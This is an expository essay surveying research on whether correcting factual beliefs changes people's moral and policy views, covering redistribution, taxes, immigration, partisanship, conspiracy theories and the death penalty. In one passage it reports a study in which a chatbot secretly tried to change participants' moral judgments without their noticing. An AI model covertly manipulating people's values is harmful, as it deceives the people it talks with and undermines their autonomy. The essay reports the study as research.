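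The participants also said how far they agreed with statements about inequality in their own country, such as that the rich are richer mainly because they have had more luck, and that the rich would work and invest less if the government raised their taxes. Worldwide, people thought luck contributed more to inequality than merit did. They disagreed more about how much redistribution would cost the economy.

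Almås and colleagues found that fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality both help explain people's attitudes to policy and why some governments redistribute more than others. Concerns about efficiency explain less. In the draft, fairness views and beliefs were uncorrelated, so the researchers could infer little from how someone divided the $6 about why that person thought the rich were rich. If people generally chose their beliefs to suit their view of fairness, the two would probably be correlated.

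### What the spectators still had to guess

Spectators in the merit group knew which worker had been more productive, but not by how much, or whether she had tried harder or was naturally quicker. Two people who both want to reward effort could disagree because they guessed differently about her effort. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) describes experiments that gave more than 7,000 Americans more information. They saw how a winner and a runner-up had performed and what they had earned, and still largely accepted extreme inequality between the two.

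Different beliefs about luck also complicate comparisons between countries. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who thinks that fate or God decides lotteries may believe that the winner was meant to have the money, so he doesn't accept the same facts as a Norwegian who has heard the same description.

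Spectators can also have different beliefs about the effects of their choice. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes a related study in which adults in Norway and Shanghai judged inequality between children. People in both places broadly agreed that children should learn that life isn't always fair, but agreement was stronger in Shanghai, and people who agreed more strongly accepted more inequality. Some of them may have expected the child who got nothing to learn something useful, in which case part of the disagreement was about how children learn.

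Finally, leaving the money alone also means doing nothing. Someone who dislikes interfering in other people's affairs would make the same choice as a libertarian, even if he thought the result unfair. Reluctance to interfere is a value too, but it isn't a view about who deserves the money.

These doubts apply most to comparisons between distant countries. Most Americans probably understand a lottery in much the same way, so differences in understanding are less likely to explain why they divided almost evenly over one.

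### When a belief about luck makes a difference

Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, had 1,975 Americans each judge both a case of luck and a case of merit, which made it possible to classify individuals. About 50 percent were meritocrats, 12 percent egalitarians and 5 percent libertarians. The other third made choices that didn't fit any of these three usual categories.

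Harrs and Sterba then compared these people's opinions on policies such as universal health care and larger unemployment benefits. Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did, by 0.88 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. The gap between the highest and lowest income brackets was 0.46. After they controlled for personal background and beliefs about the causes of inequality, the gap between egalitarians and libertarians was 0.53. So fairness views predicted opinions on policy even among people who gave similar answers about what causes inequality.

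But meritocrats who thought inequality came mainly from luck supported redistribution as much as egalitarians did, while those who thought it came mainly from merit opposed redistribution at least as much as libertarians did. These beliefs made less difference among everyone else. Harrs and Sterba found the same pattern among 10,366 people in five European countries.

If people followed the three views strictly, sharing the facts would have these effects on disagreements about redistribution:

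| Who is disagreeing | If both come to believe it was luck | If both come to believe it was merit |
|---|---|---|
| Two meritocrats | They agree | They agree |
| An egalitarian and a meritocrat | They agree | They disagree |
| A libertarian and a meritocrat | They disagree | They agree |
| An egalitarian and a libertarian | They disagree | They disagree |

Only the disagreement between two meritocrats is sure to end once they share the facts, whatever the facts are. An egalitarian and a meritocrat may disagree now because the meritocrat thinks the rich earned their money. They will agree if the evidence shows that the rich were mostly lucky, but they will go on disagreeing if it shows that the meritocrat was right. So a survey of people's current beliefs and values can't establish how much of their disagreement would survive shared facts unless we also know what the facts are.

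### Why Democrats and Republicans disagree about taxes

Choosing a tax policy involves many more beliefs than dividing $6 does. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2021) surveyed about 2,780 Americans on the income tax and 2,360 on the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. She wanted to separate disagreement about the economy from disagreement about what is fair.

In her model of how a person chooses the top income tax rate, two people can want the same rate for different reasons, like the two drug officials. If the government wastes nothing and high earners' work neither helps nor harms anyone else, the preferred rate is:

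*τ* = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *a* × *e*)

Here *g* is the value a person puts on an extra dollar for a high earner, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. *e* is how strongly she thinks high earners' incomes respond to taxes, and *a* describes how top incomes are distributed. Suppose *a* is 2. Clark sets *g* at 0.5 and believes *e* is 0.25, so he wants a rate of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 percent. Davis sets *g* at 0 and believes *e* is 0.5, so she wants 1 / (1 + 1), which is also 50 percent. If both learn that *e* is really 0.25, Clark still wants 50 percent but Davis now wants 67 percent, so correcting her mistake makes them disagree about the rate.

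Even the weight *g* can depend on a factual belief. Stantcheva points out that a person who wants to reward effort but thinks most high earners were lucky may give them less weight.

To study real disagreement, she combined each respondent's answers about tax policy into a single score. She measured the gap in scores between Republicans and Democrats, adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. Then she also adjusted for what people believed about taxes, inequality and government, and saw how much the gap shrank.

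A Gelbach decomposition divides the explained part of the gap among these measures. It multiplies the difference between the parties on each measure by how strongly that measure predicts opinions on tax when the others stay the same. Suppose the parties differ by 0.5 points in their trust in government, and each point of trust goes with 0.4 points more support for progressive taxes. Trust then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, or 20 percent of a total gap of 1 point.

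Stantcheva found these main contributions. A dash marks a measure that she didn't use for that tax or that contributed little:

| What Republicans were more likely to think | Share of income tax gap | Share of estate tax gap |
|---|---|---|
| The government deserves less trust | 23% | About 20% |
| Inequality isn't a serious problem | 21% | 12% |
| High earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% | – |
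| It is unfair to parents to tax what they leave | – | 27% |
| Parents may pass on wealth even if children's chances are unequal | – | 14% |
| Tax cuts for the rich can benefit everyone | 8% | – |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% | 4% |
| Not explained by any measure | 18% | 19% |

She concluded that the parties disagree mainly because they have different views about fairness and government, and much less because they have different beliefs about what taxes do to the economy.

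### How large is the factual share?

The rows don't divide cleanly into facts and values. For the income tax, the two beliefs about the economy come to 15 percent and entitlement, the clearest value, comes to 21 percent, but the two largest of the remaining measures mix facts with values. One covers both whether the government wastes money, which is a factual question, and how much it should try to do, which is not. The other, Stantcheva's measure of whether inequality is a serious problem, combines people's estimates of how unequal the country is with their opinions about how equal it should be.

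Depending on how much of these two measures is factual, beliefs about facts could account for 15 to 59 percent of the partisan gap on the income tax and 4 to 36 percent of the gap on the estate tax. Both ranges exclude the unexplained part of each gap, which could come from beliefs or values the survey didn't measure.

The decomposition also gives each measure a single weight for everyone. If beliefs about luck matter greatly to meritocrats and little to other people, as Harrs and Sterba found, an average weight will understate their importance to the meritocrats. This may be one reason beliefs about luck were not among the main contributors to the gap on the income tax.

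A larger problem is that the decomposition is correlational. Stantcheva warns that people may follow their party first and then adopt beliefs and fairness views that support its policies. A Republican might oppose higher taxes first and then come to believe that they hurt the economy. That belief would count toward the factual share of the gap, although correcting it might not change his opinion of the taxes.

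To test whether beliefs shape policy views or the reverse, she showed short videos to randomly chosen respondents. A video about the economic costs of taxation led people to expect larger costs but had no significant effect on their opinions about tax policy. This is stronger evidence than the decomposition provides that beliefs about economic costs matter little, at least when they change by this amount. A video about redistribution increased support for progressive income taxes by about 23 percent of the gap between the parties. But it combined facts about who earns what with the argument that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the result doesn't show which persuaded people. Experiments that correct one false belief at a time can give a clearer answer.

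The partisan gap is an average difference between two parties, so it also leaves out disagreements within each party and mistakes that both parties make. When Stantcheva asked how many households in every 1,000 pay the estate tax, the average answer was 364, while the true figure was less than one. Republicans and Democrats overestimated it by similar amounts, so this mistake can explain little of the gap between them, even if correcting it would make both parties more favorable to the tax.

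## Do people change their moral views when their facts are corrected?

A doctor who gives a Black patient weaker painkillers than a white patient with the same injury may wrongly believe that the Black patient feels less pain, even though he may seem to care less about Black people's pain. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, looked for this kind of mistake among 222 white American medical students and residents.

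The participants read about a Black patient and a white patient, one with a broken ankle and the other with a kidney stone. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a recommendation as accurate if it matched what most of a panel of ten experienced physicians would prescribe. Participants also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of which the researchers counted as false. About half the participants thought that at least one of these 11 was possibly, probably or definitely true. About a third thought this about the claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people.

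Participants who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their recommendations were accurate 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who accepted few or none rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their recommendations were about equally accurate for both patients.

But Hoffman and colleagues measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the link is a correlation. Ignorance of medicine doesn't explain it well, since a student who knew little would presumably treat both patients badly. Prejudice could explain it, if it made people both more willing to believe the myths and less careful with Black patients. *The Rheumatologist* quotes Hoffman as saying that many people who reject prejudice still hold these beliefs, but it also quotes a researcher who blames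 a lack of empathy for Black people. Beliefs about hardship are another possible cause. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, traced the tendency to underestimate Black people's pain to ideas about social status, not race as such. If they are right, correcting people's beliefs about skin thickness might not improve their prescriptions.

### What a correction experiment measures

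Researchers could find out by giving that lecture to a randomly chosen half of the students and comparing their recommendations with the other half's. This would be a correction experiment, which gives people accurate information and measures its effect on both their beliefs and the moral or policy views that supposedly depend on those beliefs.

If someone's factual belief and moral view both change, the view probably depended on the belief. If only the belief changes, the view probably has some other support, unless the belief changed too little to matter, as Adler's estimate of the drug's risk did.

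Correcting a factual mistake will usually change people's moral views less than their factual beliefs. Suppose 100 people oppose a policy and 60 of them believe a false claim about it. A correction convinces 30 of the 60, but only 10 of those 30 opposed the policy solely because of the claim. The correction has then changed 30 people's beliefs about the facts but only 10 people's views of the policy. A small average effect on views can therefore come from a few people who changed their minds completely.

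### Fact-checking a candidate

In his 2016 convention speech, Donald Trump suggested that violent crime in the United States was rising, although it had fallen a long way since the early 1990s. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people a news article about the speech, with or without a paragraph citing federal crime statistics. They then asked how crime had changed, on a five-point scale where 5 meant the largest increase.

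Trump's supporters' beliefs about crime averaged 4.17 if they read his claim alone and 3.31 if they also read the fact-check. The average was 3.62 for supporters who read another version of the article, in which Trump's campaign chairman rejected the statistics. Supporters who saw a fact-check rated the article and the federal statistics as less accurate than supporters who saw only Trump's claim did, but they still revised their beliefs about crime.

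Their opinion of Trump hardly changed. On a five-point scale, the fact-check lowered it by 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in another, and neither drop was statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers corrected a claim about jobs that Trump had made in a televised debate. Five days later, his supporters were slightly less likely to think he had won the debate, but no less likely to vote for him.

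This pattern is common. In a summary of earlier research, Coppock et al. (2023) write that fact-checks reliably make beliefs more accurate but have "minuscule" effects at best on attitudes toward the politician or group concerned. But these results are weak evidence that political disagreements are about values. A voter who supports Trump because of abortion or taxes, and who assumes that all politicians exaggerate, has little reason to switch when she learns the true crime rate. It would be more surprising if people who wanted longer prison sentences only because they thought crime was rising still wanted them after the correction, but the experiments didn't test this.

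### How many immigrants, and which ones

Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in their country. In one study, the average guess was 28 percent of the population, when the true figure was 12 percent, the political scientist John Sides reports in Good Authority. People who guess high also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so their mistake might seem to be a cause of their hostility.

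Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this by telling people the true figure. In a 2006 experiment, people who received the correction wanted slightly less immigration than those who had only guessed. In 2008, people who read the true figure wanted slightly more. When the researchers combined two experiments from 2010, they found no significant effect. Nor did the correction have a larger effect on the people who had been most mistaken. The published version covers seven experiments over 11 years and reaches the same conclusion. In one, estimates fell by 11 points among people the researchers explicitly corrected.

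Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that hostility to immigration may lead people to overestimate the number of immigrants. Few people know the percentage, so someone who dislikes immigration may pick a large one. It is also unclear how learning the true number should change a person's opinion. Someone who blames immigrants for crowded schools might feel relieved to learn that there are fewer than half as many as he thought, or he might conclude that each of them causes twice as much crowding.

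People can also keep their opinion by changing their standards. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, asked 962 Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps and what share should be allowed to. Half then learned that the true share was about 15 percent. People who had guessed too high accepted the correction but did not become more favorable to immigration. Those who had been furthest off considered a share of about 34 percent acceptable, compared with 43 percent among similar people who had not seen the correction.

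The researchers call this shifting the goalposts. If they are right, correction experiments face a serious problem, because a person's values may change when the researcher corrects her beliefs. But the same results could occur without any change in values. Someone who thinks that everyone in need should get food stamps will lower the share of immigrants she considers acceptable on learning that fewer of them need food stamps. Even the lower figure was more than twice the true share, so on average these people still thought that more immigrants should be allowed food stamps than actually received them. The researchers hadn't planned to look at this group separately, and the drop among everyone who had guessed too high was small and not statistically significant.

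Other facts about immigrants did change opinions. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal asked Americans to estimate five figures and then told half the participants the right answers. The figures were how many immigrants were unemployed, were in prison or could not speak English, as well as how many immigrants there were and how many lacked legal status. People who saw the answers had better opinions of legal immigrants, and still did a month later. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who had started with more negative attitudes.

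### Mistakes about political opponents

Americans hold false beliefs about the other political party too. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, people in one survey guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did. They also guessed that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when 6 percent were. Several studies had reported that correcting such mistakes makes people less hostile to the other side.

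In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (2024), Dias, Aarslew and colleagues reviewed 67 statistical tests from earlier studies and judged the evidence for such corrections weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 participants, they changed people's beliefs about who their partisan opponents were, which policies those opponents favored and whether those opponents supported undemocratic practices. None of these changes consistently reduced hostility or support for political violence.

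But some corrections of this kind do seem to work. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who learned that a single opponent condemned obvious wrongs became more willing to work with opponents and much less inclined to dehumanize them. *In a time of bitter polarization, Berkeley researchers find a promising solution* (Lempinen, 2024) reports that in a very large study in *Science*, correcting misconceptions about opponents worked better than the other approaches tested. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes work by You and Lee, who reduced support for partisan violence by correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how much their own side hated the other party.

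The content of the belief may explain part of this conflict. Thinking that Republicans don't mind obvious wrongs is a much stronger reason to despise them than thinking they are rich. But content can't explain all of it, because Dias and colleagues also corrected beliefs about opponents' support for undemocratic practices, and such support seems a very good reason for hostility.

### Learning about gun control

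In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) gave people far more information. They recruited 1,011 American partisans and taught a randomly chosen half of them a large set of facts about gun control, some favorable to each side. They also paid participants a little for correct answers on a test. The training moved the two sides closer together, whereas it should have pushed them further apart if people use facts mainly to defend what they already think.

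The change was modest. The supplement to *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) reports that participants moved an average of 0.15 points toward the other side's position immediately after the training, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.27 points a month later, which was. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. Participants had first stated their position on a seven-step scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support." If a point is one of those steps, and both sides moved by 0.27, the gap between them shrank by about half a step. Even mild supporters and mild opponents started two steps apart, so at least about three-quarters of the average gap remained.

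By then, participants had lost about two-thirds of their advantage on the knowledge test. They may have kept the conclusions they drew from the facts after forgetting many of the facts. But not every conclusion lasted, since they no longer differed significantly from the untrained group in which side they thought was right. The training had no effect on how people felt about their political opponents, either immediately or a month later.

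A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) warned against concluding that people generally want to learn facts that count against their views, since the participants were paid to do so. The researchers had offered the untrained group the same payment, so payment doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it does limit what the study can predict about people who choose their own news. Another reviewer noted that people seldom seek out such a balanced set of facts.

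### Arguing about a person's own evidence

The experiment that comes closest to correcting a prejudice concerned conspiracy theories about Jews. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Participants described the belief and their evidence for it in their own words. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model the researchers had instructed to argue against it. A second group talked with the same model about working from home, and a third read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

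The researchers measured belief in the theory and favorability toward Jews on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more the people who had the debunking conversation changed than each of the other groups:

| | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Favorability toward Jews, all participants | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
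| Favorability toward Jews, initially unfavorable participants | +7.3 | +6.1 |

Most participants had not rated Jews unfavorably to begin with, so the average for the whole sample hid a change among the 266 who had. That change is good evidence that false beliefs supported some of these people's hostility. Social pressure is an unlikely explanation, because the warning also made clear which answer the researchers disapproved of but changed people much less.

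The 7.3-point rise took the initially hostile participants from roughly 29 to roughly 37, an increase of about a quarter, so they still viewed Jews unfavorably on average. Their remaining hostility could have a source other than the theories, or it could come from the false belief, much of which the conversations left in place. Among all participants who had a conversation, average confidence in the theory fell only from about 82 to 67, so the experiment can't show how much hostility would remain if the false belief were gone.

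The researchers estimate that about half of each effect lasted a month. This estimate depends on whether the people who changed most at first were still the most changed later. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups still showed less belief in the theories, but no significant difference in favorability among people who were initially hostile. Because this hostile group was small, the comparison may have missed a lasting change in attitude, but the evidence for such a change is much weaker than the evidence that beliefs changed.

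### Why some corrections change views

The successful corrections generally contained more information. Stagnaro and Amsalem taught a whole set of facts, and the AI model could keep answering objections, while Hopkins and his colleagues supplied one number. But it is hard to tell whether the amount of information or its content made the difference. The five figures about immigrants included their number as well as facts about crime, work and language, which people are more likely to care about. Grigorieff and colleagues also analyzed a survey experiment in several countries and found that telling people only the size of the immigrant population was not enough to change their policy views.

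Correcting a fact can change a person's view only if the fact bears on one of their reasons for holding it. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, the model could address those reasons because it responded to the evidence each participant had supplied. Of the claims participants made in support of the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Christians, 60 percent came from just one person each, so a standard leaflet would have missed most of them. Even a tailored reply can fail if the reasons people give are not their actual reasons for holding the view.

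Trump's supporters thought poorly of the article that corrected him, yet their beliefs about crime became more accurate. Distrust may have weakened the correction, but it can't be the main reason they kept supporting him, because they had largely accepted the corrected fact.

Most corrections tend to weaken over time. Dias and colleagues followed 9,810 people and found that their beliefs about the other party fluctuated so much that, for many, the ordinary changes would probably outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. Beliefs this unstable are also unlikely to sustain a stable hatred of that party.

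Even a fact that seems relevant often changes people's policy views less than it changes their beliefs. In an experiment described in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate skeptics who read a newspaper article on climate change shifted their beliefs about its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index combining those beliefs with policy support, personal action and donations shifted by only 0.07. *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* reports that students who learned how many gun owners favored background checks and waiting periods revised their estimates by more than a standard deviation, while their own support for the two policies rose by only 4 to 7 percent. Most students already supported such policies, though, so their support had little room to rise.

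These experiments differ in too many ways at once to show which difference matters most. Many of those that failed to change people's views corrected beliefs that were unlikely to be the reason for those views. For example, beliefs about the crime rate were unlikely to be why people would vote for Trump. The experiments therefore don't show how many views would change if researchers corrected the beliefs people base them on.

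### Changing a view without correcting anything

A conversation can change someone's moral view without correcting a mistake. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After some ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgment. After the others, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

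The researchers had programmed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

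The study was small, and the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time anyway. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out as an explanation. The average they report for the neutral chats can't show whether ratings drifted toward the middle without persuasion, because it combines high ratings with low ones, and their opposite movements would cancel out.

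If the effect is real, it lasted at least as well as the change in attitudes toward Jews, even though the researchers had not identified any false belief for the chatbot to correct. The chatbot's instructions depended only on the participant's first rating. It would have given someone who rated the teacher a 3 reasons why hitting the student was worse than she thought, and someone who rated him a 7 reasons why it wasn't so bad. Both might have changed their minds for weeks without learning anything new about the incident.

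## Are the facts people cite the real reasons for their moral views?

Suppose a woman named Ellis supports the death penalty and says that it deters murder. She may have first decided that murderers deserve to die, and then come to believe in deterrence because it suited that view. Correcting her belief about deterrence would then leave her support unchanged. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this "factualization," which means constructing factual-sounding justifications for moral judgments. It is the reverse of a derivative disagreement, since the disagreement between Ellis and her opponents about executions would cause their disagreement about crime figures.

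### Justice Marshall's prediction

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. One test of whether a punishment is unconstitutionally cruel is whether it offends the public's "evolving standards of decency," but many Americans supported executions. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that they knew too little about the death penalty for their support to count. Fully informed people, he wrote, would find it shocking, unjust and unacceptable.

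John Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* sets out the claims that social scientists took from Marshall's opinion on the death penalty. They predict that people who know more about the death penalty will support it less, and that learning about it will turn people against it unless they support it as retribution. So Marshall thought that most support rested on factual mistakes, but he allowed that some people supported the death penalty because they valued retribution.

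Public support for the death penalty rose after the ruling. *Death Penalty Sentiment in the United States* (Zeisel and Gallup, 1989) reports that it was 42 percent in 1966 and had reached 71 percent by 1986. That doesn't refute Marshall, because his prediction was about informed people.

Researchers have mostly tested the prediction on students. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found that their participants knew little to begin with, and that knowledge had little effect on those who supported the death penalty as retribution. But when Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, compared students' attitudes before and after a course, believers in retribution were no more resistant to change than anyone else. Students who learned more tended to turn against the death penalty. However, students may also guess their teacher's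 opinion during a course, so comparing their attitudes before and after it can't isolate the effect of the facts.

The choice of facts matters too. *Testing Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* criticizes earlier studies for assuming that there was one objective set of facts to teach, and for ignoring how information might affect opponents of the death penalty. In its experiment, 187 undergraduates received information that favored only one side. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters didn't change significantly, which is nearly the reverse of what Marshall expected.

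### Innocent people on death row

Facts about wrongful convictions seem to matter more to people's views on the death penalty than facts about deterrence do. In Liang, Liu and Lu's *Variability of Death Penalty Attitude in China* (2019), an essay on wrongful convictions reduced Chinese students' overall support for the death penalty. Essays on deterrence and on international trends increased their support for executing people for particular crimes.

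The Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION* (2025) summarizes a December 2003 Harris Poll that found a similar contrast in the United States. Sixty-nine percent of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 41 percent thought it deterred crime. So at least 28 percent of Americans, or about two-fifths of supporters, favored it without believing in deterrence. Only 37 percent of Americans said they would still support it if they believed that "quite a substantial number" of innocent people were convicted of murder. By their own account, almost half of supporters could change their minds if they came to believe this.

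Belief in retribution may explain the contrast. Someone who thinks murderers deserve death must also believe that the prisoner is a murderer to approve of his execution, as in Lewis's example of witches. Evidence that courts convict the wrong people can therefore weaken his support for executions, while evidence about deterrence has no bearing on what a murderer deserves. So Marshall's third claim is too simple, because a retributive view can depend heavily on facts. Still, Liang and colleagues found that students who believed in retribution were less easily swayed by the essays.

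Miske (2019), in *Death Penalty Beliefs*, compared how much facts and arguments from consistency reduce support for the death penalty. Some of the 405 American participants read research findings challenging common reasons for supporting it, such as experts' doubts that it deters crime. The others read that those reasons conflicted with their own beliefs, for example because people don't normally let cost decide whether someone lives. The findings reduced support more than the arguments did. Miske then tested the effect of information about errors in death sentences, and concluded that correcting misconceptions reduces support and that people's support is based on more than a desire for retribution.

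### Would people change sides?

For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California about the death penalty. Of these, 58.8 percent favored it, 30.8 percent opposed it and 10.4 percent were undecided. Respondents generally knew little about the facts, and indicated that learning they were wrong about deterrence would not affect their attitude.

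They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. This is suspicious, because the reasons have little to do with one another. Whether executions deter murder doesn't depend on whether they cost less than prison, so someone who had examined each question separately would probably find that some answers favored the other side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude doesn't come from a set of reasoned beliefs and may be an emotional expression of a person's ideological self-image. But people may instead get all their facts from one newspaper or one group of friends. Their beliefs would then all favor one side even if they had formed their moral view after learning those facts.

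Gross and Ellsworth (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, a review of 20 years of research. They wrote that facts about deterrence and discrimination were generally irrelevant to people's attitudes, and that people knew this about themselves.

A person can truthfully say that she would keep her moral view if a factual belief turned out to be false, even though that belief is one of her reasons. Suppose Ellis thinks that murderers deserve death and that executions save lives, and considers either reason enough to support executions. If she learns that executions save nobody, she will still support them because she thinks murderers deserve death. If she instead stops believing that murderers deserve death, she will still support executions because she thinks they save lives. A survey that removes one reason at a time will wrongly suggest that neither matters.

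Removing several reasons together is more informative than removing one. Zeisel and Gallup estimated that about a third of death penalty supporters might give up their support if they were convinced that it doesn't deter and if the alternative were life in prison without parole. The second condition covers people who mainly want to keep murderers off the streets. Even so, Zeisel and Gallup thought that moral considerations determined most people's opinions.

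### Reading the same studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment made it seem even less likely that evidence would change people's moral views. They chose 24 Stanford students who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, along with criticisms of both.

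On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that favored deterrence at 1.5 on average and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had come to favor the death penalty more, and opponents said they had come to favor it less.

The researchers had asked the students how much they thought their views had changed, and had no comparison group that read something else. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the same biased reading of evidence, and again found polarization in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who started neutral and took a side. The first kind of change was real but infrequent.

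Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added a comparison missing from earlier work. They randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count from their later *Errata*) to read different pairs of reports. Some pairs suggested that the death penalty reduced crime, some that it increased crime, and others were mixed or inconclusive. People who read the mixed pair again preferred the report that favored their own side and said their views had become more extreme. But comparing the groups showed that both sides had moved toward the evidence they read.

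People who read two reports in favor of deterrence ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in it than people who read two reports against it. This gap was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. But the two groups of readers differed in their support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents. So biased reading didn't stop people from learning, and deterrence seems to have mattered more to supporters' moral view than to opponents'. Many opponents presumably object to executions even if they save lives.

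In another apparent case of evidence backfiring, an influential study found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it disproportionately affects African Americans. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues looked for this effect in two studies and didn't find it.

### Moral arguments that change factual beliefs

Evidence can therefore move moral views, at least a little. Liu and Ditto (2013) showed that moral views also affect what people believe about the facts. They first asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education, as described in Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. The more strongly people thought a practice was wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, the more harm and the less benefit they expected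 from it. Few people thought a practice was wrong but worked well.

That pattern could arise if people condemn whatever they think does harm. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto measured people's beliefs before and after they read an essay arguing that the death penalty is right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned its good or bad effects. People who read that it was wrong came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. The beliefs of those who read that it was right changed in the opposite direction.

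This is good evidence that a moral view can produce a factual belief. It doesn't show that most people's beliefs about deterrence began that way. Liu and colleagues themselves describe a process in which people adjust their conclusions and their factual beliefs to fit each other. Ellis may have first believed that executions deter crime, come to support them for that reason, and then acquired other convenient beliefs about their cost and fairness.

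Just thinking about a moral question may have a similar effect. Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked 1,500 Americans how likely various factual statements were to be true, such as that animals feel less pain than humans. Some participants were first asked whether they agreed with related moral statements, such as that it is wrong to eat animals. This made no difference to their factual beliefs on average, but people on the left and the right each moved toward the usual beliefs of their own party. Each shift was nearly as large as the gap between left and right among participants who had not first answered the moral questions.

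Barron and colleagues concluded that values shape beliefs. Party loyalty is another possible explanation, because a question about eating animals may remind people what others in their party think. In either case, something other than evidence changed what participants said about animals' pain. But participants didn't distort their beliefs when doing so could have given them an excuse not to donate money to charity.

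Some people may not think it's a mistake to let their moral views shape their factual beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For instance, someone might think she owes it to a friend to believe he is innocent of a crime. Showing her the evidence against him won't change her mind if she already knows her belief goes beyond the evidence.

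### Refusing to weigh costs and benefits

Other people say that the facts don't matter to their view. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that most American opponents of genetically modified food said they would oppose it whatever its risks and benefits. If these opponents meant what they said, proof that the food was safe would not change their minds, even if they often cited its dangers. Psychologists call a value "protected" or "sacred" if a person refuses to trade it against other things.

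People who use absolute language may only be showing how strongly they feel. Ellsworth and Ross, for example, asked whether the death penalty should be mandatory, discretionary or unavailable for various crimes. Respondents treated these options as a scale of how strongly they felt and chose "mandatory" for the worst crimes, yet there was no crime for which a majority wanted to execute everyone convicted. A person who says she would ban genetically modified food whatever its benefits might likewise make an exception for a crop that would prevent a famine, so researchers would learn more by asking her about that crop.

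### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt tried to rule out the reasons people might give for a moral judgment. As May (2012) explains in *Empirical Work in Moral Psychology*, Haidt's participants heard about a brother and sister who have sex once. Both consent, they use ample protection, and it doesn't damage their relationship. Many participants insisted that it was wrong but couldn't find a reason that fitted the story. The risk of birth defects, for example, didn't fit because the couple had used protection.

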